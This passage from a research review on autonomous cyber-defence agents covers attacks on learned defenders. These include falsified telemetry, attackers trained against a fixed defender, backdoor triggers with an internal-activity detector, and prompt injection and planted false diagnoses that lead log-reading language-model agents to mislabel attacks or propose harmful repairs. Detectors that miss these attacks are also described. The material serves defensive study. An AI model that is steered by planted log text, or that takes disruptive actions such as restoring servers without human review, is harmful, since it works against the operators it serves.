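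In both set-ups, a significant share of these attacks left the defender with fewer nodes or made it lose the critical server. The attacks were generally more effective when the attacker knew more of the network. The strongest one, in the 51-node set-up, made the defender lose the server in almost 100% of runs. A substitute trained with one learning algorithm also worked against defenders trained with another, so keeping the defender's algorithm secret offers little protection.

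The proposed countermeasure is meant to undo the tampering. At each training step, the defender assumes that a few reports are false and searches all the nodes for the corrections that would make its preferred next action look best. It then trains on the corrected reports, with or without the originals. With this countermeasure, the defender lost the server in under 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%, and it helped even when the defender misjudged the number of false reports. When there was no attack, the defender usually still learned the best policy. But searching every node made training much slower.

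Han and colleagues tested the countermeasure only in the 51-node set-up, so there is no figure for its effect on the result of 92 preserved nodes. In these tests, the attacker targeted the defender itself but did not adapt to the countermeasure. That matters because the group found that its earlier remedy, adversarial training, did not work well in the new set-up. A year earlier, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) had reported great potential in this method, which adds manipulated examples to the training data.

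### Falsified records and misleading behaviour

In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could rewrite a defender's observations. Researchers had borrowed the idea from work on image recognition, where an attacker can alter the picture that a model receives. In a network, the attacker would have to tamper with traffic and with the logs of many machines. Ordinary measures such as encryption can prevent this, and an attacker who could do it anyway would hardly need to start by deceiving the defence agent.

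Molina-Markham and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, considered it more realistic for an intruder to influence the defender's observations indirectly than to alter them directly. The intruder would choose scans, logins and break-ins partly for their effect on the defender. Encryption does not prevent this, because the intruder does not tamper with the observations themselves. The group built a training environment called FARLAND, which includes red agents (simulated attackers) that deceive the defender in this way. They noted that CybORG, another training environment, did not yet model such behaviour.

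The argument is persuasive for records in transit and for machines the attacker does not control. It is weaker for a machine where the intruder has root access, since encryption does not stop that machine from sending false reports. Han limits the attacker to falsifying a handful of nodes, which is closer to this case than to an attacker who can rewrite every log. Training data may also pass through systems with weaker protection than the live network.

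Some attackers may compromise the defence agent itself. Burbano's *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* analyses an attacker who has partly compromised the agent and uses that foothold to steer the defences. This threat model assumes far more access than Molina-Markham's. The analysis aims to identify the components that would give an attacker the largest advantage, so that defenders can protect those first.

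### An attacker that practises against the defender

Meijer tested the indirect route in CAGE 2. The threat model assumes that a company sells a trained defender whose policy no longer changes. The attacker cannot see inside the model or alter its observations, and is limited to the same actions as any other red agent. But it can practise against the defender, as anyone who bought the product could.

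The attacker first learned to reach the operational server while the defender only watched. Against the trained defender, this version never got beyond the office computers. After two million more steps of practice against that defender, it did far better. Meijer compared the attacker with the contest's two scripted attackers: B-line, which knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, and Meander, which explores and tries to take over every machine on the way. Each result below covers 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

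| Attacker | Defender's average reward | Attacker gained root access on the operational server | Defender prevented disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker almost always took control of the operational server, and in many episodes the defender saved the factory only by restoring the server at the last moment. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, the defender prevented disruption in only 49.4% of them. Sample episodes suggest that the attacker had learned to create activity among the office computers, which drew the defender's responses away from the servers the attacker had already reached.

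It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from deceiving the defender. Meijer thinks the first version failed because it had never encountered decoys, so part of the improvement may come from learning to handle them. The defender was also not one of the strongest available. Its score was close to that of the contest's twelfth-placed entry, and Meijer did not test the attack on the winners. Still, the defender stopped both scripted attackers almost every time, but failed in four episodes out of ten against an attacker trained against it.

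*Trident* (2026) reached a similar result with a different kind of attacker. It used a language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, to plan attacks and trained it against existing defenders. In CAGE 4, a later contest with several cooperating defenders, the attacker reduced their performance by an average of 628%. (Scores there are negative, so a loss can grow by more than 100%.) In another simulator, CyberWheel, it reduced the defender's reward by more than 99%. The attacker learned by itself to avoid decoys and change targets as the situation changed.

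These experiments mostly measure attacks that the defender failed to stop, not self-inflicted denial of service. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad describe intruders who disturb telemetry so that automated defences overreact or treat harmless behaviour as malicious. Meijer saw something similar by accident during training, when the attacker often kept regaining root access on one machine while the defender kept restoring it. Meijer likened this to a denial-of-service attack, then changed the attacker's rewards so that it would target the operational server instead. The table therefore does not show how much service an attacker could make this defender interrupt if that were the attacker's main aim.

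### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the agent's observations. The agent otherwise performs normally, so an organisation that tests it before installation may find nothing wrong. Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the whole training process. In one case, compromising a supporting component of the training software was enough. In others, the attacker changed a finished model before installation, or caused hardware errors in the memory of a computer running a sound model.

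Out-of-distribution detection, which warns when a situation differs from those a model was trained on, can miss a trigger because the trigger may consist of ordinary observations. Vyas's attacks also got past existing methods that try to clean a suspect model or its inputs.

Vyas therefore looked for signs of the trigger inside the agent's neural network. Some neurons behaved measurably differently when a trigger appeared, and a detector called Neural Watchdog monitors this internal activity while the agent is running. Even simple classifiers could distinguish triggered from normal behaviour, scoring up to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

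In the thesis, Vyas tested the detector against an attacker who targets the agent, but in simple grid worlds and Atari games, not in a network. Vyas also knew the trigger when comparing the neurons, whereas a company that has bought a defender would have to set the detector's alarm threshold without knowing the trigger. False alarms could also be a problem. If a defence agent made one decision a second and the detector wrongly flagged one normal decision in a thousand, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

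### Training against several attackers

A defender trained against only one attacker may learn little beyond how to counter that attacker. Kiely and colleagues found that, among the CAGE 2 entries, a policy trained against one attacker did well against it and poorly against others. A policy trained against all the attackers performed more evenly, but did worse against each one than the policy trained specifically for it.

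Some contestants trained a specialist policy for each red agent and added a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to the matching policy. This design generally scored best. The leading entry lost about 14 points against B-line and 17 against Meander over 100 steps, but another entry of the same design lost 17 and 58, so the design alone does not guarantee a good score. The selector also has to identify the attacker from observations that the attacker influences. Later researchers have put such choices into behaviour trees, which people can read.

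Other contestants used an ensemble, which gives the same observation to several policies and takes the action most of them choose. One ensemble had the best result against B-line, with a loss of about 11. But like the voting the NATO workshop considered, an ensemble is weak against adversarial input that all its members receive.

The contest tested all these designs against scripted red agents that did not take into account how the defender worked, so the results do not show whether a selector or an ensemble would withstand an attacker like Meijer's.

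The natural next step is to train the defender against such attackers. Meijer warns, based on earlier research on games, that this protects the defender against the attacker it trained with, but a new attacker can still search for another weakness. Some methods instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone, and so aim to limit the worst an attacker can do. As future work, Meijer suggests trying these methods on network defenders, and *Trident* proposes letting attackers and defenders improve against each other in turn.

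### Shaping a policy to operators' priorities

A defender can also fail its owners by pursuing the wrong reward competently. The CAGE 2 formula reflects one set of priorities, and those may change in the middle of an incident. A hospital might care most about keeping patient records secret on one day and about keeping its systems available on the next. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, adjust the agent without retraining it, by mixing two policies:

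*π*(*a*|*o*) = (1 − *α*) *π*<sub>RL</sub>(*a*|*o*) + *α* *π*<sub>align</sub>(*a*|*o*).

Here *π*<sub>RL</sub> is the trained policy and *π*<sub>align</sub> favours actions that serve the operator's current priority (confidentiality, integrity or availability). If *π*<sub>RL</sub> restores a database server with probability 0.1 and *π*<sub>align</sub> restores it with probability 0.6, then with *α* = 0.5 the agent restores it with probability 0.35. In the adaptive version, *α* is 1 whenever a server that matters to the priority appears to be under attack, and 0 otherwise.

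Mujtaba and colleagues added three critical servers to CAGE 2 and left them out of the original reward, so that the policy would not be trained to protect them. The results below are for the confidentiality priority on a network of 16 machines. "Damage" is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the critical servers.

| Defender | Original reward | Damage to critical servers | Steps that served the priority |
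|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Trained policy alone | −588 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Even mix (*α* = 0.5) | −991 | 0.29 | 53% |
| Priority alone (*α* = 1) | −3,648 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Adaptive switching | −970 | 0.28 | 52% |
| Retrained with a bonus for the priority | −723 | 0.27 | 90% |

The trained policy protected the critical servers no better than a defender that only watched. Following the priority alone protected them but earned less of the original reward than only watching did. Adaptive switching kept most of the protection and gave up much less of the original reward, though a fixed even mix did nearly as well.

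Retraining gave the best balance on this small network but did poorly on larger ones. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, the retrained agent served the priority in 6% of steps, against 51% for the adaptive agent. The adaptive agent cut damage to the critical servers from 0.59 to 0.08, but its original reward fell to −11,206, below the −8,343 of a defender that only monitored. On that network, operators would have protected a few servers but suffered heavy losses elsewhere.

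Mujtaba and colleagues also tested the method against scripted attackers that the agents had not faced in training, and the adaptive agent served the priority about as often as before. None of these attackers targeted the defender itself. The switch reacts only after an attack on a critical server, which leaves the server unprotected for at least one step. Because *α* depends on the same observations as the rest of the policy, adversarial input could also trigger the switch.

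## Behaviour trees and other explicit links between situation and response, from 2024

To learn when a trained defender in CAGE 2 will restore the factory server, an operator has to run the agent and watch, because reading its neural network won't reveal this. A stimulus-response design explicitly links a given condition in the computer network to a given kind of response, and people can inspect and change that link before they install the agent.

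It is hard to recover an explicit link between situation and response from a trained neural network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports an attempt to make a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, imitate a learned defender. The tree did not fully represent the original policy, because the tree's input described particular machines, while the policy could also work on other networks. Other researchers have therefore made the link explicit from the start.

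| Design | How it links situation and response | What a reviewer can check before installation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One condition triggers one action, such as blocking an address after a hundred failed logins | The whole link |
| Learned policy | A neural network turns the observation into a probability for each action | Only how the agent behaves in test cases |
| Behaviour tree | Many conditions and actions run in a set order, and some of them may be neural networks | The order and the written conditions, but not the inside of a learned part |

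### One tick of a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree is a readable tree of conditions and actions that an agent checks at every time step to choose its next response. Each pass through the tree is called a tick. Designers of robots and computer games used behaviour trees before network defenders did.

The tick starts at the root and proceeds depth-first, which means that the agent follows the leftmost branch down to its tips before it moves to the next branch. The tips are condition nodes, which check a fact, and action nodes, which do something. Each returns success, failure or running, where "running" means that an action has started but not finished. The control nodes higher up use these results to decide what to run next. There are two main kinds:

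- A *sequence* runs its children in order and succeeds only if all of them succeed. It stops as soon as one fails.
- A *fallback* tries its children in order until one succeeds. It fails only if all of them fail.

A small hypothetical tree for the laptop in the accounts department has a fallback at its root, with two children. The first is a sequence that checks for strange logins, checks whether a second source of telemetry confirms them, and then isolates the laptop. The second is an action that collects more data. If the logins look strange but the second source shows nothing, the sequence fails at its second step and the fallback moves on to collecting data. Each tick starts at the root, so the agent will isolate the laptop as soon as both conditions hold.

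### The published cyber-defence tree

In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built what they call an evolving behaviour tree for CAGE 2, in which neural networks fill some of the nodes. In their notation, a question mark means a condition and an exclamation mark means an action.

| Node | What it does | Written or learned |
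|---|---|---|
| *NotSelectStrategy?* | Checks whether the current defence strategy still suits the attacker | Learned, from the last five observations |
| *SelectStrategy!* | Switches to the strategy for the attacker it has identified | Relies on the same learned model |
| *GetMetaAction!* | Chooses between analysis, decoys and mitigation | Learned, with one policy for each known attacker |
| Three further conditions | Let through only the kind of action that *GetMetaAction!* chose | Written |
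| *GetAnalysisAction!* | Monitors the network or analyses a machine | Written link to the CAGE 2 commands |
| *GetDetectorAction!* | Sets up a decoy | Written rule |
| *GetMitigateAction!* | Removes malware or restores a machine | Written link to the CAGE 2 commands |

Suppose an attacker has just taken over a company server. The behaviour tree first checks whether the current strategy still fits. Its root is a sequence whose first child is a fallback containing the condition *NotSelectStrategy?* and the action *SelectStrategy!*. If the current strategy still fits, the condition succeeds and the fallback skips the action. Otherwise the condition fails, which means only that a change is due, and *SelectStrategy!* runs.

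*GetMetaAction!* then selects mitigation. The analysis and decoy branches take no action on this tick because their conditions check for a different selection. The mitigation branch restores the server, and the result passes back up to the root.

This tree shows a reviewer that the agent reconsiders its strategy before it acts. The reviewer can also check one firm limit, since Potteiger and colleagues cut the 145 possible actions to 52 and left out some machines altogether. But a neural network still determines whether the agent restores the factory server or only inspects it, so the choice most likely to cause an outage is as hard to interpret as before.

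### Finding the structure by evolutionary search

People usually arrange the nodes of a behaviour tree by hand. Potteiger and colleagues instead used genetic programming, which generates many candidate trees, then repeatedly keeps the better ones, recombines them and makes random changes. Running every candidate in CAGE 2 would have been slow, so they tested the trees in a simple game called Cyber-Firefighter.

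In the game, a fire spreads across a random network of ten connected points. The defender sees only part of the network. It can place a drone, use a drone to search the surrounding area, or put fire retardant on a point that is not yet fully burnt. These moves stand for decoys, analysis and mitigation. The search scored each tree by

*F* = *c*<sub>v</sub> × (visible points) − *c*<sub>l</sub> × (nodes in the tree) − *c*<sub>f</sub> × (burnt points, added up over all time steps).

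The weights *c* set how much each term matters, and the middle term favours small trees that people can read. The search started with 16 trees and a simple hand-made one, and ran five times for 200 generations. Its best tree scored −19.45, the same as an expert-designed tree, so the search saved design work but did not find a better defence.

The score does not penalise the use of retardant, so the search did not select for structures that interrupt fewer machines. The researchers introduced a penalty for interruption only later, when they trained the learned nodes with the CAGE 2 reward, which penalises *Restore*.

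They then tested the finished agent against RedSwitch, an attacker that explores the network like Meander, then switches to B-line's direct route at a random step between 10 and 30. The contest winner, CardiffUni, identifies its opponent in the first three steps and keeps that identification for the rest of the episode. They averaged the results over 1,000 episodes.

| Defender | Average reward against RedSwitch |
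|---|---|
| CardiffUni, which keeps its first judgement | −32.03 |
| Tree with the learned check for a change of strategy | −19.56 |
| Tree told by the simulator when the attacker changes | −17.84 |

The learned check cut the loss by 39% and closed almost 90% of the gap to a defender with perfect knowledge of the switch. Against attackers that kept to one strategy, the tree did slightly worse than CardiffUni, which suggests that the gain came from checking the attacker's identity repeatedly. The experiment did not test CardiffUni with the same check and no tree, so it does not show that the tree itself improved the defence. RedSwitch also combines two strategies that the defender had trained against, and it does not try to be mistaken for either.

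### A monitor for unfamiliar situations

A behaviour tree that switches between known strategies has no suitable branch for an unknown one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) adds a monitor that warns when events differ from those in training.

The monitor checks each transition, which consists of the previous observation, the defender's action and the observation that followed. For each of the two scripted attackers, the researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, or a million transitions. At run time, the monitor looks up how often the latest transition occurred in those records and warns if the probability is at or below a threshold *ρ*. With *ρ* = 0, it warns only about transitions that never occurred in training.

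With *ρ* set to 0, the monitor flagged 15 of 1,000 episodes against Meander and 1 of 1,000 against B-line. Raising *ρ* to 0.00001 made it flag all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 B-line episodes, so the researchers kept *ρ* at 0. The monitor had trained on both attackers, so these warnings are best read as false alarms.

When the attacker changed from Meander to B-line, the monitor warned at the next step. It also warned promptly when the researchers made B-line an unknown attacker by removing all of the defender's information about it. The warnings then continued through the episode because the defender had no suitable policy to switch to.

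The response to a warning matters as much as the warning. Samaddar and colleagues say that an agent should hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but in their tree the new node *GetSafeAction!* uses *Restore* on the affected machine. This worked well in the simulator, where a switch to a known strategy caused at most two unfamiliar transitions per episode. Without the restoration, the network kept moving into states the defender had never seen.

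On a real network, restoring a server may be the least safe choice available. Even if each of the 15 flagged Meander episodes contained only one warning, there would be 15 warnings in 100,000 steps. At that rate, an agent that made one decision a second would restore a machine without good cause about 13 times a day. An intruder who found a harmless way to produce unfamiliar telemetry could cause more restorations at will. Handing the decision to an analyst would avoid the outage caused by a restoration but would take time.

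The monitor also cannot detect deception that looks normal. It compares the defender's observations with earlier ones, so a false record passes if similar records were common in training. Vyas's backdoor triggers could get past it the same way.

### Inferring what the attacker did

A defender in CAGE 2 sees the effects of an attack but not the attacker's moves. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer those moves from two successive observations and the defender's action between them.

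The model first learns a hidden code for the inferred attacker action that turned one observation into the next. A second neural network learns to produce this code, and a third translates it into a named action, a machine and a part of the computer network. The researchers took the correct names from the simulator, which a company could not do on a live network because nobody has a list of the intruder's actions.

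| Attacker | Action correct down to the machine | Action correct down to the part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| RedSwitch | 83.83% | 95.85% |

The model did worst on Meander, the attacker that chooses its targets most randomly. If an agent used these predictions to choose which machines to restore, they would be wrong more than one time in five against Meander. For now, the tree uses the predictions only to track the intrusion, and using them to train better defenders is future work. The model also relies on evidence that an attacker can manipulate, but the attackers in the tests did not try to mislead it.

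### Attackers whose abilities grow

In October 2026 the same research group used the behaviour tree again, this time to train attackers. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, gave the red agent in CAGE 2 the new abilities to flood a machine with traffic and to break in by a stealthy method that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

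The tree rewards the attacker for each stage it completes. When flooding is available, the attacker must first flood at least three machines to distract the defender, then move through the company servers towards the factory server. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the factory server. KEEP is a newer defender that can work on networks with different layouts.

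| Attacker's abilities | Against CardiffUni | Against KEEP | Against KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original actions only | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With flooding | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| With stealth | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| With both | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The two scripted attackers never disrupted the server against either defender, but a trained attacker with no new abilities beat the contest winner two thirds of the time. Meijer had found this weakness only in a mid-ranked defender, and this result shows that a stronger entry can have it too. KEEP withstood the trained attacker until the attacker's abilities changed.

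When both new abilities were used, retraining raised KEEP's average reward from −894.1 to −39.7, while its loss against the scripted attackers grew by only a few points. But the retrained defender was tested against the same attackers it had trained against, so Meijer's warning that a new attacker may find another weakness still applies.

The flooding experiment comes close to measuring deception, because the attacker creates activity partly to draw the defender away. Against KEEP, flooding alone raised the attacker's success from 0 to 0.43. Against CardiffUni, the attacker's success fell slightly, perhaps because it had to spend time on the diversion. Potteiger and colleagues did not report how many needless restorations the diversion caused. The defender's records were also accurate, because the machines really were flooded with traffic.

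### C-MADF: a causal model and two opposed agents

The Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), published by Zhang and colleagues in April 2026, is built around the problem of manipulated telemetry. Before any learned policy makes a choice, the framework restricts what the agent may do.

C-MADF first learns a causal model from past telemetry. The algorithm links every pair of measurements, then removes a link if the two are unrelated once it accounts for other measurements. It then works out, where it can, which measurement influences which. In such a model, heavy network traffic should follow from activity by some program on the machine. Heavy traffic without such activity is suspect and may mean someone has tampered with the records.

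C-MADF turns the causal model into a map of the steps the agent may take after an alert. The agent must gather evidence before it moves to containment. It may still take a step that the causal model leaves uncertain, but under closer monitoring and possibly with human review.

Two policies then assess the 18 possible actions. One earns reward mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. Zhang and colleagues call the second policy the "Red Team", although it does not play the attacker. The system passes the case to a person if the two policies disagree too much or a score for the quality of the explanation and evidence is too low.

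The attacker in this threat model can alter measurements, delay them and add false entries to the historical data, each up to a set limit. It can tamper with only some of the telemetry channels. Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one trustworthy channel always remains, that nobody has compromised C-MADF itself, and that the causal model contains only a limited number of errors.

Their mathematical results depend on these assumptions. One result is that manipulation can raise the rate of wrongful disruptive actions by no more than the total variation distance between normal and manipulated telemetry, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance were 0.3, a rate of 1.8% could rise as high as 31.8%, so the bound is reassuring only when the attacker can change the telemetry very little.

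The experiment used CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices, labelled as attacks or harmless activity. In the table, recall is the share of attacks the system caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it labelled as attacks.

| System | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three existing detectors | 0.941 | 8.4% |
| C-MADF | 0.961 | 1.8% |
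| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the sceptic | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF with only the sceptic and the causal model | 0.972 | 25.1% |

The causal model appears to account for most of the system's performance. The last row is puzzling because the policy trained to oppose needless action raised more false alarms on its own, when it should raise fewer. Zhang and colleagues say the threat-seeking policy keeps the system sensitive to attacks, but recall went up when they removed it.

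C-MADF's precision, the share of its alarms that were real attacks, was 0.997. Together with the other figures, this implies roughly six attacks for every harmless case in the test data. In real networks, harmless events outnumber attacks. If one event in a thousand were an attack, C-MADF would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 events and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twenty would be real.

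The test also doesn't establish whether C-MADF withstands manipulated inputs. A chart caption describes the results as a response to manipulated telemetry, but the account of the experiment doesn't state how strong the manipulation was or describe an altered test set. The test mostly measures how well C-MADF classifies recorded traffic, not how its responses affect a running network. Zhang and colleagues call for tests with production logs and live attackers, and note that two policies with the same blind spot may agree on the wrong answer.

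### Permissions with a proof

A designer can also prove in advance which responses are safe. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses a shield, a table that lists the permitted actions for every state of a modelled network. The designer writes down what must never happen, and a program marks every state in which it has happened. The program then marks every state from which the attacker has at least one move into a marked state, and every state from which all the defender's moves lead to marked states. It repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The defender can stay safe indefinitely from any unmarked state, and the shield permits only actions that keep the network in unmarked states.

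This is the strictest link between situation and response in this section, but the guarantee covers only the requirement the designer wrote. Hsain and Almuhammadi proved all five of their network set-ups defensible, but against a learning attacker, an average of 80.7% of machines stayed clean in one layout and 22.7% in another with a nearly identical structural profile. The proof also assumes that both sides see the full state of the network, and a defender that reads a false state will look up the wrong row of the table.

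### When the condition is true only in the telemetry

The small tree for the laptop has the same problem. If it checked only for strange logins, an attacker who staged them could still make the agent isolate a clean laptop. A reviewer could predict this response exactly beforehand, but could not know whether the logins would be genuine.

Readability still helps, because a reviewer can trace each condition to its source and work out who can write to it. That is why the tree includes a second source. Suppose the attacker cannot influence this source, and it flags 80% of compromised machines and 4% of clean ones. Requiring both conditions then cuts wrongful isolation of clean machines under staged logins from 100% to 4%, but the agent also fails to isolate at least 20% of compromised machines. If the attacker can write to both sources, the second condition adds almost nothing.

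Few researchers test defenders against attackers who deliberately deceive them. Most of the experiments above instead used attackers that were new to the defender or had changed their behaviour. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions in cloud services, assumes that attackers write some of the telemetry and calls that assumption "unusual in this literature".

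| Study | Attacker in the test | Did the attacker try to mislead the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Potteiger and colleagues, 2024 | Switches between two known strategies | No |
| Samaddar and colleagues, 2024 | Switches to a known or unknown strategy | No |
| Samaddar and colleagues, 2026 | Follows or switches between known strategies | No |
| Potteiger and colleagues, 2026 | Trains against the defender, with flooding and stealth | Yes, through real activity; no false records |
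| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded attacks from a public collection | Part of the threat model, but the test states no strength |
| Hsain and Almuhammadi | Learns within a fully visible model | No |

*HunterAgent* (2026) measures the effect of false records more clearly, although its system investigates attacks and does not respond to them. The system combines a language model with explicit logical checks to reconstruct an intrusion from damaged logs. In the tests, the attacker knew how the system worked. When the attacker added forged network records amounting to 5% of a machine's daily volume, precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7% and recall from 81.5% to 80.4%. When the attacker instead suppressed 10% of the records of new programs starting, precision fell only to 88.2%, but recall fell to 76.9%. Forged records mainly produced false findings, which could lead a response agent to isolate healthy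 machines, while missing records mainly hid real steps of the attack.

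## Language-model defenders that read what attackers write, from 2025

A defender in CAGE 2 receives a short code for each machine, such as "scan" or "break-in". An attacker can make the code misleading but cannot add a sentence to it. A language-model defender reads the log entry itself, including any words an outsider put there. This helps in investigations because the model can connect an odd username on one server with an error message on another, even if nobody wrote a rule for that combination. However, attackers can also use the text they put in logs to try to persuade the defender to change a correct decision.

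### Evidence and instructions in the same text

A language model receives its task and its evidence as one sequence of text. In the laptop example, the operator's request to investigate the strange logins might come first, followed by several hundred log entries. The software that assembles the sequence can put labels around the entries and add a warning not to follow instructions inside them, but the labels and warning are also text. The model has learned in training to treat some passages as instructions and others as evidence, but no fixed mechanism guarantees that it does so correctly.

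In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such a model a "confused deputy", an old security term for a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. For example, an outsider who cannot isolate a company's server might trick the company's agent into doing it.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) explain in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security logs are especially exposed to manipulation. In most other settings, an attacker has to place text in a document or web page and hope that the model opens it. A defender's own systems record hostile requests automatically, so a single request can carry both an attack and text meant to make it look harmless.

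### Summaries, recommendations and executed actions

Researchers have measured three kinds of error, which leave the defender with different chances to recover.

| What the model produces | Possible error in the laptop example | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Leaves out the failed logins | An analyst who reads the original logs |
| A recommendation | Advises doing nothing, or isolating a healthy machine | An analyst who has to approve it |
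| An executed action | Isolates a healthy machine | Limits built into the agent's tools |

A wrong summary can be worse than a wrong action. Staff may notice within minutes that a server has gone offline, whereas a summary that leaves out an intrusion can hide it for weeks. The surrounding software can also turn one kind of error into another. If it closes every alert that the model labels harmless, a wrong label closes the alert without an analyst seeing it. Success rates for the three kinds of error are therefore not directly comparable.

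### Misleading labels and summaries

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. They used four kinds of injected text and four levels of defence, giving 48 combinations. They tested each combination on 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks and carried the injected text.

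The four kinds of text were direct orders, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's structure, and orders disguised as encoded data. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind in each case, and the average over all kinds and tasks.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
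| Marked fields and a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

Direct orders never made the model label an attack harmless, whatever the defence, but they spoiled up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Disguised orders never worked. These two kinds lower the average, so the final success rate of 11.8% understates the risk from an attacker who knows which kind works. Against the same defence, the most effective kind succeeded in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the task.

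Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model has to decide what to mention and how much weight to give it. With no defence, imitations of the log's structure spoiled 96% of summaries. These summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but hardly any explicitly called it harmless. A monitoring program that searched only for a false "harmless" label would therefore have missed nearly all the spoiled summaries.

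Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers did not reliably help with labels. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of cases when the fields were only marked as untrusted, and in 33% when the model also had to choose from a fixed set. The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the increase is probably real. A fixed set stops the model from repeating an attacker's words, but the model can still pick the wrong answer.

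Karanjai and colleagues found higher rates in a larger test of three commercial models. Their collection has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks succeeded in 83.4% of cases on average, and a variant designed to evade filters that check one entry at a time succeeded in 76.4%. Combining defences on the input, instructions and output reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The two studies used different models and measures of success, so the gap between their figures gives little indication of which defences are better.

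One of the four aims in that test was to create false alarms. Most work on misleading language models is about hiding attacks, so there is less evidence on how easily an attacker could provoke a self-inflicted denial of service.

### A false cause in place of an order

The clearest comparison between orders and false explanations comes from agents that repair faults in a company's software. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that read logs, measurements and traces, work out why something has failed, and propose or carry out a repair. These agents use telemetry much as a cyber defence agent does, although they do not hunt for intruders.

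The attacker in this study can use only the company's public website or similar interfaces. They have no password, cannot alter stored records and do not know which language model the agent uses. They aim to make the agent choose a repair that weakens security, such as returning a program to an older version that has known flaws.

The researchers tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs, running each five times. When given false but plausible diagnoses, the agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of these 180 trials. This figure measures wrong recommendations, which a fully autonomous agent would also carry out.

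They then replaced the false diagnoses with ten well-known forms of prompt injection and tested these on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded. The agent recognised the telemetry as malicious in 53.6% of these runs and ignored the injected text in most of the others.

An order is easier to recognise than a false cause because it conflicts with the agent's task. An agent looking for the cause of an error has no reason to expect a log entry containing an order to abandon the search. But the operator did ask it to find a cause, so it can accept a false one and still appear to be doing its job.

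Genuine logs also contain many explanations of errors. Suppose that one ordinary entry in a million contains an order addressed to an AI system, while one in a hundred explains why something failed. Filtering out every order would remove almost no genuine entries, but filtering out every explanation would remove some of the agent's most useful evidence. To tell a false explanation from a true one, the agent has to check it against something the attacker did not write. The behaviour tree for the laptop used a second source of telemetry for the same purpose.

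An agent that accepts the planted explanation can also finish its task without investigating further. Pasquini and colleagues call their method "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of trained systems to find shortcuts to a good score, and in this case the attacker supplies the shortcut.

Three existing prompt-injection detectors scanned everything the agents read. Two caught none of the false diagnoses and the third caught 15%, apparently because they had learned to recognise commands rather than false claims. None of them flagged any harmless text.

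A careful engineer might have noticed the false entries, since many looked malformed and a record of a failed request would not normally include advice on repairing the server. But the agents often made the diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details about the system that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of a program. A reviewer who checked those details would find them correct, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it seems. When the researchers repeated the trials, replacing outsiders' text with neutral placeholders before the agent read it stopped every attack.

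The false security-test claims in the FBI's December notice also offer the agent an innocent explanation instead of an order.

### Agents that run commands

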